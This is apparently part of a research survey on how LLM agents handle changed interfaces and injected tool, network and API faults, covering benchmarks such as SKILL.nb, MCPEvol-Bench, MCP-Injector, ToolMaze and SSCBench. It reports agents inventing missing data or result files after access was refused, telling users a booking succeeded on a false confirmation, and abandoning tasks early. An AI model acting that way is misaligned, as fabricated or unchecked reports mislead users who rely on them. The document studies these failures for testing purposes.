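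If the first check fails, the agent tries to fix the problem before running the code. If the code's result fails the second check, the agent follows the written procedure instead. If that fails too, it works from the purpose alone, much as an agent without a saved workflow would. A moved button may therefore slow the agent down on one step without making the rest of the workflow useless.

With the old memory, SKILL.nb scored 1.7 points lower than with an empty start in one comparison and 0.6 points higher in the other. Both differences are well within the noise, although a loss of a few points remains possible. The researchers discarded every lasting change, so the test covered checks, fallback and temporary repairs, but not whether permanent repairs work after an upgrade. They also don't report how often the agent fell back on the written procedure, so we can't tell from the upgrade test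 how much each part contributed.

A separate test on 258 hard tasks, without a version change, compared the full method with versions that lacked either the checks or fallback. The full method solved 38.4% of the tasks, compared with 32.6% without the checks and 31.0% without fallback. Each figure comes from a single sweep, and the confidence intervals overlap. The checks had a clearer effect on updates to saved workflows, reducing the share of updates that broke something that had worked before from 18.6% to 3.3%.

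El Hattami and colleagues also measured permanent repair without a version change. With up to two attempts per workflow, SKILL.nb fixed 72.9% of its failed workflows, with a 4.2% regression rate on tasks that had previously worked. The other two methods fixed 58% and 63%, with regression rates of 17% and 15%. Each method repaired its own failures, so SKILL.nb may have had easier or harder cases than the others.

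The paper doesn't report token use for the upgrade test. On the 258 hard tasks, maintaining the workflows used about 36,000 tokens per solved task, on top of the tokens the agent used to do the work. A version that stored only written instructions used 57,000. Over five rounds of the full benchmark, maintenance tokens per solved task fell to 69% of their first-round level as the saved workflows stabilized. An upgrade that broke many workflows at once would presumably increase maintenance token use again.

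### Renamed parameters and extra tools

APIs change in similar ways. In July 2025, the payments company Stripe renamed a parameter for payout timing. A few months earlier, it had replaced its methods for retrieving an upcoming invoice with one for creating a preview. A saved call that uses the old name or an old method will fail. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that an agent's store of past calls will fill up with invalid records unless it tracks API versions, and describes such tracking as "essential but rarely implemented".

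An agent that receives the current schema (the machine-readable list of a tool's parameters) has an easier task, because the schema includes the new name. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) measured the effect of three interface changes on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. In each of 300 examples, the model had to turn a conversation into a tool call. The correct call stayed the same apart from any new parameter names.

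| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated examples in the tool's description | 76.0% | 74.7% | 1.3 |
| Renamed parameters | 76.7% | 76.0% | 0.7 |
| One extra tool with a similar description | 75.7% | 71.0% | 4.7 |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | 5.0 |

Accuracy before the change varied by a point between rows even though the test conditions were the same, so the losses from renamed parameters and outdated examples could be noise. Adding a tool lowered accuracy more. But every example originally had only one tool, so the model didn't have to choose between tools until the second was added. Adding a 21st tool to a list of 20 might have a smaller effect.

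Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked whether these changes were realistic by comparing them with 11 entries in the official changelogs of Stripe and the note-taking service Notion. Six entries corresponded directly to changed documentation or parameters, three resembled the extra tool, and two were larger restructurings that the test doesn't cover. Stronger models may be less sensitive to such changes. On a second benchmark with heavier changes, GPT-4o-mini's score fell only from 86.5% to 84.0%.

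Neither the changelog comparison nor the experiment covers changes to the data that a tool returns. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, changed data formats did little harm, but the agents could read the new field names in each result. A saved script that always takes the price from the third column can't adjust in this way.

### Changing MCP servers

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined the published histories of 515 MCP servers, the programs that provide these tools and their descriptions. Developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the earliest versions and withdrawn 22.1% by the latest version. In a separate check of remotely hosted servers, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks.

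Old server versions often no longer run, so Liu and colleagues simulated updates. They had Claude Opus 4.5 edit the source code of 123 servers, making one type of change per round, such as adding a tool, adjusting a parameter or rewriting a description. They told it to preserve the original functions. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks on the original servers, and again after three and five rounds of changes. A judge model scored how well they fulfilled each task on a scale of 1 to 10.

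After five rounds, GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7.22 to 6.18, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 7.15 to 6.77. Invalid calls and wrong tool choices did not increase significantly, but errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about a third.

In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original tool accepted city names, and the agent received all the trains between the two cities. The revised description mentioned that another tool could supply station codes. The agent looked up codes, searched only one station in each city and missed the other trains. Its score fell from full marks to 5. Every call was valid, so checking the format of the calls would not have caught the mistake.

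The agents read the current descriptions at the start of each task and had no saved workflows, although Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to disrupted workflows. The changed servers may simply have been harder to use, since the updates tended to add tools and text. Adding a tool lowered scores by an average of 0.96, rewriting a tool's description by 0.81, and removing a tool by only 0.13. The updates mostly removed redundant tools, so the small effect of removal doesn't show that agents cope well when a tool they need disappears.

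The choice of tasks probably contributed too. Liu and colleagues wrote the tasks for the original servers and kept those that agents had attempted there with satisfactory results, so later changes could preserve or worsen the match between task and server but not improve it. Their test with 50 real older versions supports this explanation. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the older ones, so scores were higher after the developers' real updates. This suggests that agents do worse when a task was written for a different version of the server, whether older or newer, although Liu and colleagues present the result as confirmation that updates cause declines.

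### Locators, schemas, checks and fallback

A script lasts longer if it finds elements by something that designers rarely change. Coordinates change with the layout, and class names in the page code often change with the styling. The "History" button has a dedicated test identifier in GitLab 18.9 but not in 16.11. Developers add these identifiers so that automated tests can find elements. Stable identifiers add no overhead when the script runs, but only the website's owner can add them, and they don't help if an upgrade adds a step or removes the function.

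Before reusing a saved API call, an agent can read the current schema. This reveals renamed parameters and missing tools, although the descriptions take up space in the context window. The agent can't tell from the schema that a parameter has kept its name but changed its meaning, unless the documentation mentions the change. *MCPEvol-Bench* also shows that an agent can follow a new description and still get a worse result.

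A program can compare each call with the schema before the call runs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' version checks the tool's name, the required fields and the structure of the arguments. If it finds an error, it sends the model a list of the problems and asks for one correction. With all three changes in place, the check raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on the 300 examples and from 58.0% to 80.5% on a second set of 200. It recovered 19 of the 22 calls that the changes had broken in the first set and 33 of the 45 in the second.

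About a third of the gain on the first set, and a quarter on the second, came from examples the model had already failed before the changes. A plain retry raised accuracy by only one or two points, but it is a weak comparison because the researchers ran the model at temperature 0, where repeating a prompt usually produces the same call.

The corrections increased token use by 33% on the first set and 47% on the second. In a repeat of the second set, they added about 3.5 seconds to the average call. Their success also depends on the model. Llama-4-Scout often left out the tool's name, so there was no schema to compare its call with, and the method recovered only one of its 11 broken calls.

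A check of the call's format can't detect a valid call that does the wrong thing. Only two of the 22 broken calls in the first set were of this kind, and none in the second, but those tests mostly changed names and lists of tools, which tends to produce visible errors. Changes in meaning would probably produce more silent errors. A check on the result, such as SKILL.nb's check after each step, can catch some of these if it tests whether the user got what they wanted, as an end-state check does.

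Falling back to fresh exploration handles the widest range of changes, because the agent needs only the goal and a working interface. It also takes the most time and compute, and it brings back the variation between runs that the saved procedure was meant to avoid. An agent that starts afresh after every small redesign gains little from its saved work, so this fallback works best as a last resort for the step that failed. It also requires a check that detects the failure.

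None of these studies compares the four remedies on the same upgrade. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) leaves the question of whether learned skills remain valid to future evaluations. The GitLab upgrade would be a suitable test if the experiment also included an agent without memory, a script with stable identifiers and several runs of each task.

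## How tests make APIs and networks fail

An API can fail even when nobody has changed it. An airline's server may be overloaded, a connection may drop halfway through a reply, or a cache may return yesterday's fares. Many such faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out for faults in messages between agents. Testers therefore inject them, usually with a program that sits between the agent and whatever it calls.

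### What the agent receives

An explicit error comes with a message or status code, such as 429 (too many requests) or 500 (server failure). A timeout is also an explicit error once the scaffold stops waiting and reports it. A damaged response arrives as though the call had worked, but it is empty, cut short or in the wrong format. A plausible wrong response has the right format and no error message, but its content is false, such as a price of $121 for flight A instead of $212.

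Whether a damaged response looks plausible depends on where the damage falls. An agent can see that something is missing if a list of flights breaks off in the middle of a price, but the list looks complete if it breaks off right after the third flight.

Faults also differ in how long they last. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) defines a transient fault as one that soon clears by itself, an intermittent fault as one that comes and goes in bursts, and a permanent fault as one that recurs on every call until somebody fixes the cause. The table gives an example of each combination for the flight search.

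| | Transient | Intermittent | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | One search times out | The server rejects calls whenever traffic is heavy | The agent's access key has expired |
| Damaged response | The connection drops during one reply | One of several servers returns garbled text | Every reply has its prices in the wrong data type |
| Plausible wrong response | A cache returns an old fare once | One of two copies of the database is out of date | The server always converts the currency wrongly |

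Retrying a call gets past a transient error and may get past an intermittent one, but it won't work if the key has expired. A plausible but wrong response contains no obvious error to prompt the scaffold or the model to retry.

### A proxy between the agent and the website

Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, test browser agents with a proxy, a program that relays network traffic and can change it on the way. Web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to hold two encrypted connections, one with the agent's browser and one with the website. A request passes through it as follows:

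1. The tester installs a certificate that makes the browser trust the proxy, and routes the agent's traffic through it.
2. The agent requests a page. The proxy decrypts the request and checks it against the tester's rules.
3. The proxy passes the website's reply on unchanged, delays it or replaces it.
4. The agent observes the resulting page and chooses its next action.

Each rule specifies which addresses to affect and when. The tester can name one URL or write a pattern that matches many. The fault can affect the k-th request, the first k requests, every k-th request, or a set number of requests chosen at random. These settings also determine how long the fault lasts. If only the first request for the search page fails, the agent can recover by refreshing, but if every request fails, the fault is permanent.

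The experiments used three faults. The first added a 10-second delay and showed a network error page, and the second returned a 500 error. The third delayed the page's JavaScript files by 10 seconds, so the page loaded with some images or buttons missing or broken.

The same test setting can affect some sites much more than others. Intercepting five scripts per task had almost no effect on the live websites in the WebVoyager benchmark, because they load many scripts. The simulated websites in two other benchmarks load few, and losing one disrupted them much more. The effect of a delay also depends on the software that operates the browser. Agents using Playwright did worse with delays of more than 5 seconds, while agents using Selenium did worse only after 30 seconds. A tester who reports a "10-second delay" should therefore also report the site and the browser software.

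The method requires no changes to the agent's or benchmark's code. Kara and colleagues ran each benchmark without the proxy and with a proxy that injected nothing. The proxy didn't lower success rates, but it made tasks take about 10% longer. The proxy can alter anything that travels over the network, including pages, scripts and status codes, but it can't reach tools that run inside the agent's program. It may also fail with software that accepts only one certificate, or in containers where the tester can't install one. To change a single fare, the tester would need a script written for that website's format.

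### Middleware in front of MCP tools

Iannillo and colleagues inject faults closer to the agent, where it calls tools through the Model Context Protocol. Their program, MCP-Injector, acts as a tool server to the agent and as a client to the real server. For each call, it reads the tool's name and arguments, decides whether to inject a fault, acts on that decision and logs it.

The proxy can return an error, delay a reply by 30 seconds or never reply. It can also forward the call to the real server and alter the result by changing a few characters, replacing words or returning the wrong data type. The 30-second delay is within the connection's 60-second time limit. A delay longer than the limit would cause a timeout, so the test would no longer measure how the agent handles a slow but successful call.

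MCP-Injector creates its errors without contacting the real server, so an agent that gets an error when it tries to book can retry without risk of booking twice. After a real error, the first booking may have gone through, so a retry could create a second one.

To choose a realistic mix of faults, Iannillo and colleagues collected problem reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 public MCP server repositories. A language model classified 57,240 discussion threads, most of which did not describe a failure. The table shows the 13,824 threads that described a failure with a clear type and persistence, grouped by what an agent would receive.

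| | Transient | Intermittent | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 97 | 669 | 9,075 |
| Damaged response (wrong data type) | 1 | 47 | 511 |
| Plausible wrong response | 1 | 170 | 1,910 |
| Late or missing response | 5 | 218 | 1,120 |

Permanent faults make up 91.3% of the reports and transient ones 0.75%, but these shares don't measure how often calls fail. A developer has a reason to report a fault that keeps coming back, but few would report a timeout that cleared up on the next attempt. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call the mix of faults a stress profile.

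MCP-Injector makes the test even harsher by how it applies the mix. It draws a fault at the run's first tool call, and if the fault is permanent, it affects every later call to every tool. Permanent explicit errors account for 65.6% of the draws, so in about two-thirds of runs no tool ever works, even though many of the reported bugs presumably affected only one tool.

Intermittent faults have almost no effect in this test. After an intermittent fault is drawn, it stays in place for about 4.3 calls on average and affects each call with a probability of at most 10%, but the median run made only two tool calls. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that agents encountered were transient or intermittent. The experiment therefore measures how agents cope with permanent faults and provides almost no information about transient or intermittent ones.

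Some of the simulated wrong responses are also crude. The incorrect-output setting replaces each word with a random value of the same type 35% of the time. A fare list scrambled this much is easier to recognize as wrong than one with a single false price. MCP-Injector doesn't truncate responses, omit parts of them or change their schema. It also can't affect web pages in a browser, tools that the scaffold calls without MCP, or the model itself.

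### Altered responses from the model's API

The model usually runs on a provider's server, and calls to it can also fail. AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), simulates these failures by altering the model's response before the scaffold receives it. To do this, it modifies the HTTP client, the part of the agent's program that sends requests to the model and receives its responses. The tool works with agents that use OpenAI-compatible APIs.

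Suppose the model replies with a call to hold_flight for flight A. AgentChaos can replace the reply with an error or a timeout, empty it, cut it to 30% of its length, garble its characters or give it the wrong structure. Each of the six faults can affect either the text of the reply or the tool call. The fault can occur once, on every call, on each call with a 30% probability, or on the first three calls only. This gives 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 settings. Another nine vary the position of the fault, and eight simulate more complex cases, such as a cache that returns an earlier response, which brings the total to 65.

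When a test damages the model's replies, the damage reaches the scaffold first. If the scaffold can't read a reply, it may call the model again or end the run. If it accepts the reply and adds it to the context, the damaged text appears there as the model's own earlier output. The test may therefore measure the scaffold's error handling more than the model's.

In an example published with the tool, a simulated server error replaces the model's answer with the text "[API ERROR] HTTP 500: Internal Server Error." A real 500 error also has a status code, which many programs use to trigger a retry. The example records no code for the altered response, so a tester should check that the scaffold's normal retries still happen. If they don't, the test may make the agent look more fragile than it is.

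AgentChaos can corrupt the model's request for a flight search, but it can't make the airline's server return a wrong fare. A complete test would need to inject faults at several points. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects them into model calls, tools, safety checks and messages between agents.

### Giving two agents the same faults

If each call has a 20% chance of a fault, a ten-call run has two faults on average, but about 11% of runs have none and 12% have four or more. A comparison of two agents can therefore depend on which one happened to get fewer faults.

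A deterministic schedule reduces this problem by calculating each fault from a seed, so the same inputs always produce the same fault. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) compares five ways of organizing an agent on 100 synthetic tasks. Its seed for each possible fault depends on the task, the method under test, the trial, the recovery attempt, the step and the fault rate.

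The seed has to include the recovery attempt. Otherwise, a retry of the same step would produce the same fault, and every transient fault would become permanent. But the seed also includes the method, so each method has its own seed and usually gets different faults at the same step. The methods therefore share only a set of trial numbers, although Suresh Babu and Agrawal describe the schedules as matched. Leaving the method out of the seed would give them the same faults.

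Even the same fault schedule doesn't guarantee equal exposure, because agents make different sequences of calls. A fault scheduled for the fourth call may hit a search by one agent and a booking by another, while an agent that finishes in three calls avoids it. In the MCP-Injector study, one scaffold averaged 8.6 faults per run and another 1.8, partly because they made different numbers of calls.

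A tester can attach the fault to an event instead, such as the first call to confirm_booking. Every agent that tries to book then meets the fault at the same stage. *AgentCheck* (2026) studies a single agent more closely by recording its tool calls and applying a selected fault for comparison. Both methods still require repeated runs.

### Exposure and retries

With a fault rate of r per call, the probability that a run of n calls meets at least one fault is:

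P(at least one fault) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At a fault rate of 0.2 per call, one of the levels that Suresh Babu and Agrawal tested, a three-call task has a 49% chance of at least one fault (1 − 0.8³) and a ten-call task has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A benchmark with longer tasks is therefore harsher at the same rate, which is realistic because longer tasks also meet more faults in practice. But a tester who wants to compare recovery on short and long tasks should inject a fixed number of faults per run, as the rules in WAREX allow.

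Retries greatly raise the chance that all ten calls succeed if the faults are explicit and independent. If the scaffold retries a failed call up to twice, the call fails for good only when all three attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008. All ten calls then succeed with a probability of 0.992¹⁰, or about 92%. If the fault is permanent, the retries fail too, and the probability is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, the same as without retries.

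Many real faults fall between these extremes because an overloaded server is likely to still be overloaded a second later. If q is the probability that a retry fails after the previous attempt failed, every attempt at the call fails with probability 0.2 × q². The table assumes that faults on different calls are independent.

| q | Call fails for good | All three calls succeed | All ten calls succeed |
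|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (independent attempts) | 0.8% | 98% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 86% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 12.8% | 66% | 25% |
| 1 (permanent fault) | 20% | 51% | 11% |

All four rows have a fault rate of 0.2, but the chance that all ten calls succeed ranges from 11% to 92%. A fault rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports task length, fault persistence and the number of retries. The delay between retries also matters, because a longer wait gives an overloaded server time to recover, which lowers q.

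A test's outcome can depend on the exact number of retries. If a rate limit blocks the first three attempts, a scaffold that retries twice fails, while one that retries three times succeeds.

These figures are for individual calls, and an agent may still complete its task after a failed call by using another tool. If faults are independent, two retries keep most of them from reaching the model. A fault occurs in 89% of ten-call runs, but the model receives an error in only about 8%. Plausible wrong responses trigger no retry, so at a rate of 0.2 they reach the model in 89% of ten-call runs.

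### When a failed run counts as evidence

A tester first has to confirm that the agent encountered the fault. In the MCP-Injector experiment, 55 of the 450 runs assigned to the fault condition (12.2%) had no fault. In 29 of them the agent made no tool call, and in the other 26 the injector selected an intermittent fault that never occurred. The average task score fell by 60% over all runs, and by 67% when those 55 were excluded. Both figures are imperfect measures of the fault's effect, because the first includes runs without faults and the second leaves out runs in which the agent answered from memory, which is one way of coping without tools.

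Even when the fault reaches the agent, a failure can have several explanations. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies plausible but wrong tool responses in *τ-bench*, the customer-service benchmark. In one test, the agent asks to change a reservation, and the tool returns "status: success" but leaves the reservation unchanged. The agent then tells the user that the flight has changed. It may have made this claim without checking, or it may have read the unchanged reservation and ignored that evidence. The outcome is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which one happened.

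To support the claim that an agent relied on a fault despite contrary evidence, He and colleagues require three things:

- The fault must give the agent a false statement that matters to the task, and normal tool calls must be able to reveal the truth before the agent uses it. The researchers accepted a test case only after recording a sequence of calls that did so.
- The record of the run must show that the false statement reached the agent, and that valid contrary evidence reached it before it first used the affected fact. The evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false statement, concern the same booking and request, and be unaffected by the fault. It must also be enough to refute the statement without information that only the tester has.
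- The agent must have relied on the false statement in a message or an action. Looking up the value to check it doesn't count.

The study used 120 test cases and five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The fault took effect in 1,189 of 1,191 runs, so delivery was rarely a problem. A much bigger problem was that, in the false-confirmation test, the agent often hadn't seen evidence that the confirmation was false before relying on it. In the main analysis, the agent relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs. It had seen the unchanged reservation beforehand in only 17 of those 101 runs. It saw the reservation afterwards in 27 and never saw it in 57.

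A tester could correctly report that 72% of runs relied on the false confirmation, but agents ignored contrary evidence in only 17 of the 101 failures. The other 84 are still failures for the user, since the agent could have checked, but they call for a different remedy, such as an instruction to read the reservation after every change. He and colleagues measured this gap only in their own runs, so their study doesn't show how many published tests have the same problem.

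Small details of the interface can determine whether an agent sees the evidence. When the researchers removed a cue to read the reservation back, the number of runs in which the agent saw the truth in time fell from 54 of 115 to none. The number in which it relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115. Benchmark failure rates for the same fault and models could therefore differ greatly depending on one cue.

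The evidence was clearer in a test that changed the date of a return flight to an earlier one. The same response also gave the date of the outward flight, so every agent had the information needed to question the change. Agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs that the researchers could evaluate.

He and colleagues also tested whether software could make these judgements from the record of a run, comparing several automated methods with human reviewers' decisions on 120 runs. One language model, given a description of the specific fault, found 83% of the runs in which the agent had relied on it. But the model also wrongly flagged 16 of the 20 runs it judged in which the agent had not relied on the fault, and it identified the exact step where the reliance began in only 49% of cases. A model that recognizes an injected fault in the record may therefore wrongly report that the agent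 relied on it.

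## How agents respond to failed and malformed tool results

If a flight search times out, the agent should first notice that it has an error instead of a list of flights. It can then repeat the search once or twice and, if that doesn't work, try another method, such as a second search tool. If every method fails, it should stop and tell the user that it couldn't get the fares. A tester can check the trajectory for each of these steps.

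| Step | What the trajectory should show | Opposite behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | The agent rejects or checks the result | It continues with partial or wrong data |
| Retry within limits | A few repeats, then a change of approach | It repeats the call until it runs out of steps |
| Try another route | A switch to another tool or source | It gives up after the first error |
| Stop and report | A truthful account of what failed | It invents the missing result |

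*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that scores these steps. Its 400 tasks use 270 simulated tools. The agent attempts each task without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault. A fault is either an explicit error or a plausible wrong value, and it is either transient or permanent. Before the test, software lists every valid sequence of calls, so the agent can take any of them and still be scored correctly. A quarter of the tasks have only one valid sequence, and if a permanent fault blocks it, stopping counts as a success.

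The benchmark's recovery rate covers only runs in which the agent met the fault. It is the share in which the agent retried successfully, took another route or stopped when no route remained. A second measure penalizes wasted calls. If *c* is the number of tool calls from the first faulty response to the end of a successful run, and *c\** is the smallest number that would have been enough, then:

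recovery cost = 1 − c\* / max(c, c\*)

An agent that needed two more calls and made five has a cost of 0.6. A failed run has a cost of 1.

### Giving up and repeating the same call

The 2025 WAREX experiments by Kara and colleagues are an early example of agents giving up. They used GPT-4o, which completed few of the tasks even without injected errors. A proxy injected either a network error or a server error, and some runs included an extra instruction to refresh the page after a transient error.

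| Benchmark | Tasks | No fault | Network error | With refresh prompt | Server error | With refresh prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 660 | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 112 | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 643 | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, runs with a network error averaged 3.2 steps, compared with 12.6 for runs without a fault, because the agent immediately reported the task as infeasible. The cost per task fell by 71%, so a sudden drop in an agent's running costs may mean that it has stopped doing the work.

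WebVoyager's scaffold sends the agent to Google after an error, which may explain why a server error on one site did less damage in WebVoyager. Kara and colleagues suggest that after a network error, the model inferred that Google would be unreachable too and gave up. But many of the agents must have kept trying, because the runs with network errors took more steps than usual (24.4 against 17.1).

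The refresh prompt recovered about 40% of the loss from network errors on WebArena and about half of the loss from server errors. On REAL, the prompt made the agent persist after a network error, and runs grew from 6 steps to 19, but completed tasks fell from five to four. The WebVoyager results are less certain because the paper's table shows a gain of 11 points after server errors, while its text reports 0.25%.

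GPT-4o behaved differently with API tools. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested it and 11 other models on ToolBench-X, a set of 1,106 tasks with faulty tools. After the first failed call, every model most often called the same tool again, in 44% to 76% of runs. Fewer than 12% of runs ended immediately. GPT-4o was among the models with high retry rates, so whether an agent gives up seems to depend on its scaffold and tools as well as its model.

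Human reviewers and software confirmed that every task in ToolBench-X has at least one working recovery path. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, still completed only 51.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.0%. The table gives the 12 models' average for each kind of fault.

| Fault | Example | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | A price arrives with an added unit or inside an extra layer of data | 58% |
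| Specification drift | A field's name differs from the documentation | 42% |
| Execution failure | The tool times out or crashes | 33% |
| Conflict between sources | Two tools return different or incomplete evidence | 32% |
| Invocation error | Software between the agent and the tool drops an argument | 26% |

Agents did best when the tool result contained the right value in an unusual format, and worst when they made a correct call that was altered before it reached the tool. Each kind of fault appears in different tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain some of these gaps.

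More frequent retries were not associated with higher accuracy. Tian and colleagues argue that agents fail mainly because they don't work out what is wrong, and tested this on 200 tasks with five models. When an agent failed a task, they gave it either ten more rounds or a brief hint saying what was wrong with the tools. Extra rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 points. The hint raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points, recovering 60% to 80% of the accuracy lost to the faults. GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, reached 52% with extra rounds and 84% with the hint.

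The comparison supports their argument, but a deployed agent can't count on such a hint, because giving it required knowing that the task had failed and which fault had caused the failure. The gain shows how much a perfect diagnosis would help these models.

Tian and colleagues also classed 48.6% of the failed runs as "ineffective continuation", in which the agent kept calling tools without recovering, and 26.7% as early abandonment. The first figure is partly a product of their method, since they drew the line between many and few calls at the median, which would put about half of the runs on the "many" side whatever the agents did.

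### Answers without the missing data

In the MCP-Injector study, Iannillo and colleagues ran two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three scaffolds. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted 25 tasks three times with faults, for a total of 450 runs. Depending on the combination, 88% to 97% of these runs still ended with an answer, but most of the answers were poor. The average task-completion score, assigned by a judge model, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

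The most common outcome, in 56% of runs, was a partly complete or partly correct answer. In one run, the agent retrieved some data about the nutritional content of fruit and filled the gaps from memory. A user might have no way to tell which figures had been retrieved.

The judge sometimes gave this behaviour a high score. One agent lost access to its event search, answered a question about upcoming AI conferences from memory and scored 9.4. Another told the user that it couldn't reach the map search, offered to try a different approach and scored zero. The 60% drop in the average therefore reflects low scores for some truthful reports and high scores for some unsupported answers. When Iannillo and colleagues gave credit for fulfilling the task only if the agent had used suitable tools, the drop in the task-fulfilment score grew from 58% to 63%.

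Faults were not the main reason that agents skipped their tools. Agents gave a plausible answer without evidence from a tool in 27 runs with faults, but also in 21 of the 450 matching runs without faults. Some of these answers were harmless. One agent converted units without using a tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools.

In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found clearer cases of agents inventing data. They gave a coding agent six tasks that required it to fetch data from a service, write a result file and run tests. When the service refused access, the agent could only write a result file by making up the contents. It did so in two of the six tasks with Qwen3-8B and in three with Qwen3-32B. Six tasks are too few to estimate a rate, but the results show that an explicit refusal doesn't always stop an agent from producing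 a result.

### Finding another route

ToolMaze separates faults that a retry can fix from faults that require a new plan. The table gives the percentage of the 400 tasks that each model completed, for three of the nine models tested. In the rows marked "warning", the prompt for runs with faults included a warning that tools might fail and descriptions of ways to recover.

| Model and prompt | No fault | Transient error | Permanent error | Transient wrong value | Permanent wrong value |
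|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warning | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, warning | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.3 | 18.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, warning | 44.5 | 48.8 | 24.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |

Both rows for each model used the standard prompt when there was no fault, so the first column shows the same test run twice. The two results differed by 0.8 to 3.5 points across the nine models. Most of the drops and gains in the other columns are much larger.

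Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 28 points to a transient error that a single retry would have got past. It lost almost nothing when a warning in the prompt suggested retrying, so it could evidently retry a failed call but often didn't without that suggestion.

The warning helped less after permanent errors, where the agent has to replan. Agents recovered most often when a task had a direct substitute for the failed tool. They did worse when there was no alternative and they had to stop, and worst when the alternative involved a different chain of calls. The harder tasks were also longer, averaging 11 calls at the hardest level and about 5 at the easiest, so task length may have affected recovery as well as the number of routes.

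### Plausible wrong values

The lowest scores in the table come from silent failures, which Suresh Babu and Agrawal define as incorrect, unsupported, stale or inconsistent results that the system returns without detecting a problem. Their silent failure rate is the number of these results divided by the number of completed outputs.

Retry logic doesn't help when a tool returns a wrong value without an error, because nothing triggers a retry. Suppose a search returns $121 for a $212 fare and the agent repeats it anyway. If the fault is permanent, the second search also returns $121, which would seem to confirm the wrong price. If the fault was transient, the second search returns $212, and the agent has two prices and no reason to trust either. To detect the error, the agent needs independent evidence, such as the price on the booking page, or a rule that the value breaks. A negative stock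 count, one of the examples that Zhu and colleagues give, breaks such a rule, but a fare of $121 doesn't.

With the warning prompt, agents recovered from an average of 81% of transient errors across the nine models, but only 28% of transient wrong values. For permanent faults, the rates were 38% and 18%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to excessive trust in tool outputs.

MCP-Injector's results support the same conclusion. Agents made an average of 4.2 calls per run when every tool returned an error, and 7.5 when the tools returned no error but about a third of the words in their text had been replaced. The agents apparently kept working with the damaged text, although the extra calls could also mean that some were checking it.

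A warning can make agents more suspicious of tool results. With one, Gemini's success rate with transient wrong values rose from 7% to 43%. But Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in runs that contained a fault. An agent that distrusted every result would have improved in this test too, but in normal use it would waste calls or reject correct data. To measure that effect, a tester would have to give the same warning to agents whose tools all work.

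Suresh Babu and Agrawal instead used an orchestrator, a program that supervises the agent's steps, to check intermediate results and the final output with a verifier. If the verifier rejects something, the orchestrator picks a repair for the likely cause, such as fetching fresh evidence. When they injected wrong but plausible values, the orchestrator's silent failure rate was 0.0%, while systems without a verifier returned wrong outputs more often.

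This result depends heavily on what the verifier can check. The orchestrator recovers only from failure types its designers defined in advance, and here the same people designed both the faults and the checks. In a travel system, a verifier could compare a fare with the airline's record, but if that record is wrong, the verifier will approve the mistake.

### Model size

Iannillo and colleagues conclude that greater scale did not improve fault tolerance in the two models they tested. They divided each agent's score with faults by its score without them. The estimated difference in this ratio between the 20-billion- and 120-billion-parameter models was only −0.009, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.39 to 0.37, so the result is compatible with a large advantage for either model.

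The larger model also produced an answer in fewer of the runs with faults (91.1%, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model). About half of that gap existed without faults, and chance could explain the rest. The larger model had little opportunity to do better anyway, because no tool ever worked in about two-thirds of runs.

Zhu and colleagues found that larger models recovered more often, but they conclude that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly than basic ability. Across six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with gains of 17.9 points in tasks completed without faults and 4.9 points in the recovery rate.

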